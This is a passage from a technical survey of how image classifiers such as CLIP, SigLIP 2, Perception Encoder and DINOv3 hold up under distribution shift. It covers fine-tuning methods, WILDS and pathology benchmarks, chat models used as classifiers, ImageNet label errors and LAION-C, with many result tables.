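The evidence is more mixed for photographs. Models trained on LAION-Natural kept the full effective robustness of ordinary LAION models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so drawings in the training data don't explain CLIP's advantage on those test sets. Copies of test images in the training data don't explain it on ObjectNet either, because ObjectNet's pictures became available only after OpenAI had assembled CLIP's training data. LAION is also no closer than ImageNet to any of the three test sets by the nearest-image measure.

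This could mean that CLIP has learned to recognize objects in a way that carries over to unfamiliar rooms and angles. It could also mean that web photographs already show many objects in odd positions, which a measure based on the single closest image would miss. Testing this would require removing such photographs from the training data, as the team did with renditions, but that is harder because nobody has a clear rule for what counts as an unusual view. Shi and colleagues' two-set measure doesn't settle the matter either. With that measure, the LAION models included in the fit kept a 1.8-point advantage on ObjectNet, but the larger downloaded ones fell 1.4 points below the plane.

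CLIP's losses still vary widely between test sets. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a mid-sized CLIP model, which scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNetV2, 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 25.5% on ImageNet images with synthetic corruptions. All four sets cover the same 1,000 classes, so the scores can be compared directly, and the losses from ImageNet are about 6, 21 and 41 points. The researchers also tried more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions during use, without labels. The best result on ImageNetV2 was 64.0%, and no method got above 31% on the corrupted images. Effective robustness cannot be calculated from these results because they include no ImageNet-trained baseline.

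The choice of test sets also favors CLIP. Researchers designed most of them to expose the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and a model with different training data is likely to have different weaknesses. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) instead builds a test from shortcuts CLIP relies on. Such a test has the same limitation as ImageNet-A and would exaggerate CLIP's typical loss. LAION-C, a later test set, uses distortions meant to be rare even in web data.

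## What fine-tuning does to the gap

Developers who have labeled data for a task usually fine-tune a pretrained model on it instead of using the model zero-shot. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned scored higher on both the original and the new data than networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies on CIFAR-10 and the FMoW satellite images, but followed a different line on the iWildCam camera-trap images, whose position also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

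Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint explains the difference. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, while the training cameras in iWildCam show animals from relatively few. Pretraining may therefore make a network invariant to changes in viewpoint, which helps at a new camera. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so this invariance would help little there. The conjecture is untested, and invariance to lighting, pose or background could also matter.

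In one test, ImageNet classifiers were applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, and only answers that matched a CIFAR-10 class were allowed. These classifiers did not follow the line that relates other models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to their accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. They still did worse on the new images, but their accuracy on the two sets was closer to equal. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. The result also means that fine-tuning can move a model onto the line.

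### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Their main models had been pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, these models rose above the ImageNetV2 line, peaked and then fell back to it by the end. Networks that started from random weights never rose much above the line. Changing the learning rate, the loss function or the number of layers trained had little effect on the pattern. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, some effective robustness remained at the end.

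Effective robustness can disappear during fine-tuning while accuracy on the new data is still rising. For example, a hypothetical model might score 90% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-10.1 halfway through fine-tuning. The probit line for CIFAR-10.1 (slope 0.842, offset −0.216) predicts 80.6%, so the model is 3.4 points above the line. If the finished model scores 97% and 91.4%, it lies exactly on the line, but a user should still prefer it because it is 7.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than it was halfway through.

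The loss still matters because a model that kept its early advantage would do even better. At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified about 10% of the images that no other model in the comparison got right. Larger networks, larger and more varied pretraining datasets, and fine-tuning on harder examples all raised the peak, although the harder examples lowered ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve the advantage, but none combined high effective robustness with high ID accuracy.

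### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for the damage. It divides a network into a pretrained feature extractor B and a last layer, the head v, which turns features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning changes both parts, usually starting from a random head.

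In their simplified model, both parts are linear, so the output is f(x) = vᵀBx. With a squared loss, one step of training on an example (x, y) changes B in proportion to

(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so training leaves the features Bu unchanged. Training therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of inputs in unfamiliar directions. The head adapts to the changed features and then gives wrong answers for inputs whose features didn't change.

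A small example shows how large the error can get. Let each input have two coordinates and the correct answer be their sum. Suppose pretraining has found a perfect feature, b = (0.71, 0.71), and every training input lies along the first coordinate.

- **Linear probing** keeps b and learns v = 1.41, which is right for all inputs.
- **Fine-tuning** in very small steps from v = 0 ends at v = 0.88 and b = (1.13, 0.71). The model still answers 1 for the input (1, 0), but it answers 0.62 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is also 1.

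The remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, is to train the head alone and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head already fits the training data after the first step, so there is no error left to distort the features. Their proof that LP-FT avoids the problem covers only perfect pretrained features, so its value for real networks has to be tested by experiment.

They tested the three methods on ten shifts. Each cell below gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

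| Training data → new data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3% / 92.3% | 91.8% / 82.7% | 97.5% / 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 97.3% / 82.4% | 91.8% / 85.1% | 97.5% / 90.7% |
| Animals → other kinds of the same animals (Living-17) | 97.1% / 77.8% | 96.5% / 82.2% | 97.8% / 82.6% |
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 84.5% / 55.5% | 89.4% / 79.7% | 91.6% / 80.7% |
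| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5% / 32.0% | 49.1% / 36.6% | 51.8% / 36.8% |

Averaged over all ten shifts, out-of-distribution accuracy was 59.3% with fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing and 68.9% with linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT). Linear probing was less accurate than fine-tuning only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble those in the original datasets. The largest gain over fine-tuning was on DomainNet, where the shifted data include photographs, which were already plentiful in the pretraining data. In such cases, linear probing and LP-FT preserve something the model learned before fine-tuning.

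Two checks support the mechanism. The first suggests that training for too long doesn't fully explain fine-tuning's lower OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at the point with the best OOD test accuracy, which no developer could do in practice, and it still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing selected in the same way. In the second check, on Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images farther than those of unfamiliar ones, as predicted, but only about 13% farther. LP-FT moved both about one-twentieth as far as fine-tuning did.

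The method needs good pretrained features. With an older, weaker form of pretraining, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the new data. *AutoFT* (2024) later tested LP-FT on a mid-sized CLIP model. LP-FT raised average accuracy on five ImageNet shifts from 54.8% to 60.5%, but its macro F1 (times 100) on the new iWildCam cameras was 34.7, against 35.0 for plain fine-tuning. CLIP's features suit web photographs much better than camera-trap images, and its zero-shot score on those cameras was only 11.0.

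*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to examine how fine-tuning changes CLIP's features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks another network's internal vector into a short list of features that people can often name, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of CLIP's original features were still in use. Adding a penalty on the squared distance between each image's old and new vectors kept 67% of them in use. The penalty also raised average accuracy on four shifted test sets from 59.1% to 64.5%, and ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 82.8%.

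The paper's own method, which penalizes the use of features that were inactive before fine-tuning, kept 78% of the original features and averaged 64.6% accuracy. Another method, which mixes the weights of the old and new models, kept only 43% but still averaged 64.4%. Limiting the overall change evidently brings most of the benefit, and controlling which features change adds very little on these test sets. The share of features kept is also a poor guide to accuracy.

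### Mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the method as WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes a zero-shot model as usual, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If θ₀ holds the zero-shot weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the final model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than either original. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data.

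The table below shows the reported accuracies for CLIP's largest vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The effective robustness column uses the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 (slope 0.946, offset −0.309). The last column gives the average across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap in points | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points | Average of five shifted sets |
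|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 70.5% | 6.1 | 5.8 | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.5% | 6.7 | 3.6 | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 7.3 | 2.2 | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 78.8% | 8.2 | 1.3 | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 | 0.3 | 68.6% |

Standard fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points but removed nearly all of its effective robustness there, much as Andreassen and colleagues had found for other models. It also lowered average accuracy on the five sets by almost five points. The equal mix was more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on the five-set average. On ImageNetV2, it kept less than half of the zero-shot model's effective robustness and had a slightly larger gap, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would have rejected the mix despite its higher accuracy.

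Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer, where mixing the weights is the same as mixing the outputs, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. The mixed output therefore tends to follow whichever model handles the image better. They leave open why accuracy stays high along the line when all the layers change.

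WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. When a smaller CLIP model was fine-tuned with two different learning rates, its ImageNet accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as eight. Accuracy on the original data therefore can't show which setting is better. Mixing the weights largely removed the disadvantage of the worse setting. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) addresses the same problem when only a few labeled images per class are available. Its method leaves the pretrained model unchanged, trains several small add-on networks with randomly chosen settings, and averages their outputs. Roschkowski reports that this is more accurate and more robust than using any one of the networks.

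The equal mix isn't always the best choice. For BASIC-L, a stronger zero-shot model, it averaged 83.4% on the five shifted sets, slightly below the 84.1% that the model reached without fine-tuning. It can also do worse than standard fine-tuning when the zero-shot model is very weak. Morelli and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP model on iWildCam, where its zero-shot scores were 8.7 on familiar cameras and 11.0 on new ones. They list 47.2 and 35.6 for standard fine-tuning, but only 38.6 and 30.8 for the equal mix. The fine-tuning scores come from another paper, so the equal mix may not have used the same fine-tuned model. However, *AutoFT* also found no gain from mixing with the same kind of model, whose scores stayed at 48.1 and 35.0 when α was chosen by accuracy on familiar cameras.

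### Have pretrained models closed the WILDS gaps?

The WILDS collection includes iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, and Koh and colleagues published baseline scores for all three. Camera traps offer the clearest comparison with later models, because several papers report macro F1 on both familiar and new cameras. The first row of the table is the baseline from Koh and colleagues, and all the CLIP models are the largest version. The zero-shot, standard fine-tuning and equal-mix scores for CLIP come from Wortsman and colleagues, and the rest come from *AutoFT*.

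| Model on iWildCam | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WILDS baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| PNASNet, standard training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Large vision transformer, standard training | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 15.1 | 15.5 | −0.4 |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 52.1 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| CLIP, equal mix of weights | 55.8 | 46.1 | 9.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with its pretraining loss | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
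| CLIP, fine-tuned with a learned loss, then mixed | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

Zero-shot CLIP has no gap, but only because it scores about equally poorly on images from both sets of cameras. Fine-tuning opens a 12-point gap, but it also more than doubles the score on the new cameras.

The best OOD score in the table is 21 points above the original baseline, but the gap has shrunk by less than five points. Much of the progress therefore raised ID and OOD scores together. Moving from PNASNet to a large vision transformer, for example, added about three points to each and left the gap unchanged. Fine-tuned CLIP and PNASNet also have similar ID scores and score about the same on the new cameras.

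The equal mix, by contrast, has the same accuracy as the vision transformer on familiar cameras and is 4.7 points more accurate on new ones. This is better evidence than the smaller gap that the equal mix is less sensitive to the shift. However, the two models may differ in more than the mixing of weights, and repeated runs can differ by a point or more.

The model in the last row was trained with AutoFT, which tries hundreds of combinations of nine loss terms and other training settings. It picks the combination that scores best on 1,000 labeled images from cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. For a smaller CLIP model, choosing with images from the training cameras instead lowered the score at the test cameras from 38.3 to 35.8, close to plain fine-tuning. A combination chosen for satellite images scored only 35.5 on camera traps. A small set of labeled images from other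 new sites may therefore help more than a better general recipe for fine-tuning.

More images from the same sites may add very little. For British wildlife, *Standing on Open Shoulders* fine-tuned an open model on between 10% and 100% of its regional training images. Macro F1 on held-out crops was 0.990 with a tenth of the images and 0.993 with all of them. On images from new sources, the strict species score stayed between 0.767 and 0.773. (The new test also requires finding the animal, so subtracting one score from the other would not give the gap.)

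For FMoW, the OOD score has clearly improved, but the change in the gap is uncertain without an ID score for the worst region. Worst-region accuracy on later images was about a third in the original baseline, 49.5% with the equal mix of Wortsman and colleagues, and 51.8% with AutoFT. The ID figures for the last two are 73.0% and 72.1%, but Wortsman and colleagues report overall accuracy, and AutoFT apparently does too. Subtracting the scores would therefore combine the effect of time with the difference between regions.

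The evidence is thinnest for Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. The original baseline's accuracy fell 22.9 points, from 93.2% on familiar hospitals to 70.3% on a new one. Wortsman and colleagues, AutoFT, and Morelli and colleagues all tested iWildCam and FMoW but not Camelyon17, so their results don't show how much of that loss remains after fine-tuning.

### Tissue images and the limits of size

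Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images. In July 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* compared 12 of them, ranging from about 80 million weights to more than a billion, with two older ResNets. The benchmark froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top, so it measures the pretrained features, not the effects of full fine-tuning. All four of its datasets have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a small patch of tissue contains tumor.

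The metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive patch above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. ROC-AUC can stay the same even when accuracy falls. For example, if a new stain lowers every patch's tumor score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but many tumor patches may fall below the cutoff for a positive prediction.

One part of the benchmark altered the images in 11 ways, including noise, changes of stain, blur and rotation. For each alteration, a search looked for the version that hurt the model most within a set limit, and the benchmark then averaged AUC over a range of limits:

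PPI = (1/L) Σ_l AUC(τ_l),

where τ_l is the l-th of L evenly spaced strengths. The average was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and color, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. Values below 0.5 are possible because the search actively looks for damaging changes. Robustness rose modestly from small to mid-sized models and leveled off at roughly 300 to 600 million weights. Mid-sized models such as Virchow2 and UNI2 were often among the best, and those with more than a billion weights brought no further gain.

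The other part left the images unaltered and is closer to a natural shift. In ordinary cross-validation, random splitting puts similar patches in both the training and test sets. The benchmark instead grouped each class's patches into five clusters by feature similarity, trained on four fifths of the clusters and tested on the rest. It repeated this with each fifth as the test set and compared the average AUC with that from random splits.

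| Data or models | Change in AUC with dissimilar test patches |
|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (NCT), average | −0.02 |
| PanNuke, many tissue types, average | −0.23 |
| Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-Optimus models, average | about −0.07 |
| ResNets and earlier or smaller pathology models, largest loss | −0.36 |

PanNuke's random splits partly explain its large loss. They can put patches from the same patient or slide in both the training and test sets, which inflates the ordinary score.

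Pathology pretraining clearly helped, since the best of these models lost much less than the ResNets. Across models and datasets, the number of weights correlated only weakly with AUC on dissimilar patches (0.22, p = 0.096). The paper also reports a slight decline above 600 million weights, but the confidence interval for that slope runs from −0.16 to 0, so the data are compatible with a plateau. Only a few models exceed a billion weights, and the models also differ in pretraining data and design, so a fair test of size would train several sizes on the same images.

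The clusters also don't correspond to hospitals. One of the four datasets, PatchCamelyon, contains lymph-node tissue like that in Camelyon17, but the benchmark only grouped its patches by similarity. A model could do well on unfamiliar-looking patches and still fail on another hospital's scanner, or the reverse. To find out whether the 22.9-point loss has shrunk, researchers would need to report accuracy at both the training hospitals and a new one.

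## How the largest vision models of 2025 and 2026 score

Developers of general vision models usually report accuracy on both ImageNet and its variants, so recent progress is easier to measure on these datasets than on tissue images. Three models from 2025 have especially complete scores. SigLIP 2 (Google DeepMind) and Perception Encoder (Meta) learn from web images and their captions, as CLIP does. DINOv3 (Meta) learns from about 1.7 billion images without captions or labels. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) measures classification on ImageNet's validation set, which is not enough to calculate the loss in accuracy under distribution shift.

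### Zero-shot accuracy

The next table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The CLIP row repeats OpenAI's 2021 figures. The DINOv3 row comes from *DINOv3* (2025) and is for a mid-sized version of the model with an added text encoder. The other scores come from a comparison in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Weights in image encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
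|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best version | 0.3 billion | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 72.3 | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| DINOv3 with text encoder | 0.3 billion | 82.3 | – | – | 80.5 | 93.0 | 85.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | 17.5 billion | 83.9 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| LiT-22B | 21.7 billion | 85.9 | 80.9 | – | 87.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 96.6 | 90.5 |
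| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |

Only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, so only their scores can be subtracted from the ImageNet score. Perception Encoder loses 5.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 8.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, where CLIP lost 6.1 and 16.0. For the other three sets, the papers don't give ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes. For example, Perception Encoder scores seven points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so the higher score doesn't show that its pictures are easier. ObjectNet scores also depend on which classes are included. Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313.

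The number of weights is a poor predictor of how models from different developers rank. EVA-CLIP has about nine times as many weights as Perception Encoder but scores lower on all six sets.

### Gap, error ratio and effective robustness

DINOv3's largest version has no text encoder, so its developers trained a linear probe on ImageNet and tested it on the variants. They did the same for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The table below compares zero-shot classification and linear probing on ImageNetV2. The effective robustness column again uses the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted, which may be less reliable for models this accurate. The first row is the mid-sized CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested.

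| Model | Use | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap in points | V2 error ÷ ImageNet error | Effective robustness in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, mid-sized | Zero-shot | 66.7% | 60.9% | 5.9 | 1.18 | 6.9 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 1.35 | 4.9 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 1.36 | 4.8 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | Linear probe | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
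| Perception Encoder, largest | Linear probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 1.72 | 0.9 |
| DINOv3, largest | Linear probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 1.60 | 2.0 |

Whether CLIP or zero-shot Perception Encoder is more robust depends on the measure. Perception Encoder, the newer model, has a slightly smaller gap, but CLIP has a lower error ratio and higher effective robustness. Much of the difference in effective robustness arises because it is measured in percentage points, and the same distance on the probit scale covers fewer points near 100%. On the probit scale, CLIP lies 0.18 above the line for ImageNet-trained networks and Perception Encoder 0.16. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 19 points between the two models, almost exactly parallel to that line.

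The linear probes look worse than the zero-shot models on all three measures, although they are more accurate on ImageNetV2. They are less accurate on the sketches, where Perception Encoder scores 76.5% zero-shot and 71.9% with the probe. The two papers may have prepared the images differently, but SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern. A probe leaves the network's features unchanged, so the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described can't be the cause. Fitting the last layer to ImageNet is enough to remove most of the effective robustness.

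### Larger models in the same family

A fair test of size needs models that differ in little else. The Perception Encoder and DINOv3 families don't qualify because their smaller models were trained partly to imitate the largest one, a method called distillation. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) came closer by training four sizes of model on the same collection of 10 billion web images. The table shows these models' zero-shot scores at the same image resolution.

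| Weights | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap in points | V2 error ÷ ImageNet error | Effective robustness in points | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 79.1% | 72.5% | 6.6 | 1.32 | 4.9 | 74.5% |
| 303 million | 82.5% | 76.8% | 5.7 | 1.33 | 5.1 | 83.0% |
| 400 million | 83.4% | 77.8% | 5.6 | 1.34 | 4.9 | 84.8% |
| 1 billion | 84.5% | 79.2% | 5.3 | 1.34 | 4.9 | 87.1% |

As model size increases, the gap shrinks, the error ratio rises slightly, and effective robustness stays at about five points. So on ImageNetV2, the larger models follow the family's trend. The comparison isn't perfect, because the smallest model had an extra round of training on examples that a larger model helped to select.

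ObjectNet accuracy rises much faster, by 12.6 points for a 5.4-point gain on ImageNet. On the probit scale, a line through the smallest and largest models has a slope of 2.3, and the two models in between lie within 0.2 points of it, though a close fit with only four models is weak evidence of a trend. Whether effective robustness on ObjectNet rises with size depends on the slope for ImageNet-trained models on the same classes, which the SigLIP 2 paper doesn't report.

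ImageNet accuracy can also stop distinguishing between models. *CanViT* (2026) points out that the DINOv3 developers published only ReaL accuracy for their smaller models. ReaL uses corrected labels for ImageNet's validation images and accepts more than one answer where appropriate.

| DINOv3 model | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million weights | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |
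| 86 million | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| 300 million | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| 840 million | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

Between the second row and the last, ReaL accuracy rises by about one point, while accuracy on each shifted set rises by more than 14. A developer who compared only ReaL scores would see almost no benefit from the larger network. Going from the 840-million-weight model to the largest, which has eight times as many weights, adds very little on any of the three sets. The smaller model learned from the largest one, so this doesn't show that the largest was unnecessary.

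Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar spread among 3,000 vision transformers of varied design. Within each group of designs, accuracy varied by an average of 1.4 points on ImageNet and 3.8 points on shifted test sets, where the largest spread was 11.9 points. They conclude that in-distribution accuracy isn't a very good guide to out-of-distribution accuracy, though the two could still follow a close linear trend over a wider range of accuracies. Their models share weights from three large networks, and half of their eight test sets are synthetic, so the spread may differ for separately trained models on natural shifts.

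### Data and training methods at a fixed size

Models of the same size can differ as much as models of different sizes. DFN, a CLIP-style model with about 300 million weights, nearly matches the SigLIP 2 model of that size on ImageNet, with 82.2%, but scores eight points lower than it on ObjectNet, with 74.8%. Tschannen and colleagues note that DFN's developers chose its training data with a filtering network they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. This may have raised its ImageNet score without helping as much on other test sets. The two models' training methods also differ, so data selection may not explain the whole gap.

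Bolya and colleagues tested training methods while keeping the data and computing budget fixed. Five changes, including larger batches and a higher final image resolution, together raised accuracy by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by 5.0 points on average across ImageNet and five of its variants. The researchers infer that better training can raise robustness, while ImageNet accuracy depends more on data.

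That inference depends on how much the average would have risen from the ImageNet gain alone. Taori and colleagues had found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each point gained on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. If that rate still held and the other four variants rose point for point with ImageNet, a 2.1-point gain would add about 4.6 points to the average. Most of the reported improvement could therefore follow the existing relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the variants. The evidence is stronger for one change, heavier alteration of the training images, because it raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points and the average by only 0.7.

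### Chat models on the same images

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) gave chat models a list of all the classes and asked them to pick one for each image. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
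| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Specialist fine-tuned on ImageNet | 90.9% | 84.2% | 95.5% | 74.2% |

GPT-4o is 6.2 points above the ImageNetV2 line, close to CLIP at a similar ImageNet accuracy. Gemini scores higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. No classifier in the earlier studies did, so Gemini's two scores may not be comparable.

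How researchers pose the question can change a chat model's score by more than a typical distribution shift does. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested LLaVA-OneVision, an open chat model, on 31,250 ImageNet images. It scored 43.4% when it had to pick a name from the full list and 62.0% when it could answer freely and software matched its answer to the nearest class. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 75.4% against 70.9% for free answers. Scores are higher still on multiple-choice questions with four options, but they are 10 to 15 points lower when the wrong options resemble the right one than when they are random.

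*AdaLoop* (2026) tested several chat models of late 2026 zero-shot on 24 visual puzzle tasks, such as paper folding, jigsaws and counting points, each with an ID and an OOD version. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the ID versions to 80.6% on the OOD versions, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. GPT-6 Astra had the smallest drop of the three but the largest ratio of OOD to ID error (2.6, against 1.8 for Claude Opus 5.5). These results don't measure how much accuracy the models lose on photographs.

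### Label errors near the ceiling

When a model is right on about 90% of ImageNet images, many of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the validation images of 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals that only experts can tell apart. About 38% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 4% showed nothing from any class. On another 2,972 images, or 9.5%, the new labels did not include the original one.

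Kisel and colleagues report how often each model was right by the old labels, by the new ones and by both. We can use these figures to calculate how often a model repeated a rejected label.

| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Disputed images: gave the rejected label | Disputed images: right by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% | 28% |
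| DINOv3, comparing images with ImageNet's training set | 84.2% | 85.6% | 54% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% | 38% |

EVA-02 predicted the rejected label on most of the disputed images, which adds almost six points to its accuracy under the old labels. It has evidently learned some of the patterns in how ImageNet was labeled. Under the new labels, its lead over GPT-4o falls from 13.7 points to 7.7.

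This makes every accuracy drop measured from ImageNet harder to interpret. A model trained on ImageNet can gain points by repeating its labeling mistakes, and may lose them on a test set with different labelers even if it recognizes objects just as well. DINOv3 may be an example. With linear probes, it scores 0.7 to 0.9 points below SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on ImageNet, but within 0.2 points of both on ImageNetV2 and ReaL.

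The new labels have faults too. The annotators could see a model's top 20 predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them. When Kisel and colleagues rechecked images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases.

### Familiar styles and much-used test sets

High scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are hard to interpret because training images collected from the web include many drawings and paintings. DINOv3 compares two networks of the same design, ConvNeXt-Large. One was trained on the larger ImageNet collection with its labels, and the other learned from the largest DINOv3 model. At the lower of two resolutions, the second network scores 0.7 points lower on ImageNet-ReaL, 4.3 points higher on ObjectNet and 22.9 points higher on ImageNet-R. The second network may have gained mainly from more varied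 styles in its training, since becoming less sensitive to every kind of change might have raised its ObjectNet score more. However, the two networks also differ in training method.

Developers now also use the variants while building their models. Bolya and colleagues tracked average accuracy on ImageNet and five variants while they tuned Perception Encoder's training. The variants are therefore no longer untouched tests for models tuned on them, although years of similar reuse did little visible harm on the original ImageNet.

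ImageNet-A also reveals little about Perception Encoder's own weak points, because the images were chosen from those that ResNet-50, a design from 2015, misclassified. Perception Encoder's score of 92.6% shows that it avoids nearly all of those mistakes.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test from distortions that web-trained models had not seen in training. They easily found pictures in LAION with the noise, blur and compression that ImageNet-C adds artificially, so they designed six stranger distortions. These are synthetic, so LAION-C doesn't measure natural distribution shift.

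The team grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", and kept 273 validation images for each broad class. They applied six distortions at five strengths, which gave about 131,000 test images. They set the strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be guessing at the highest level.

EVA-G, the best model in the table of results, is a large vision transformer. For comparison with the models, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

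| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: patches of other pictures with similar colors replace each tile | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines: short strokes redraw the image | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched: regions and color channels shift sideways | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
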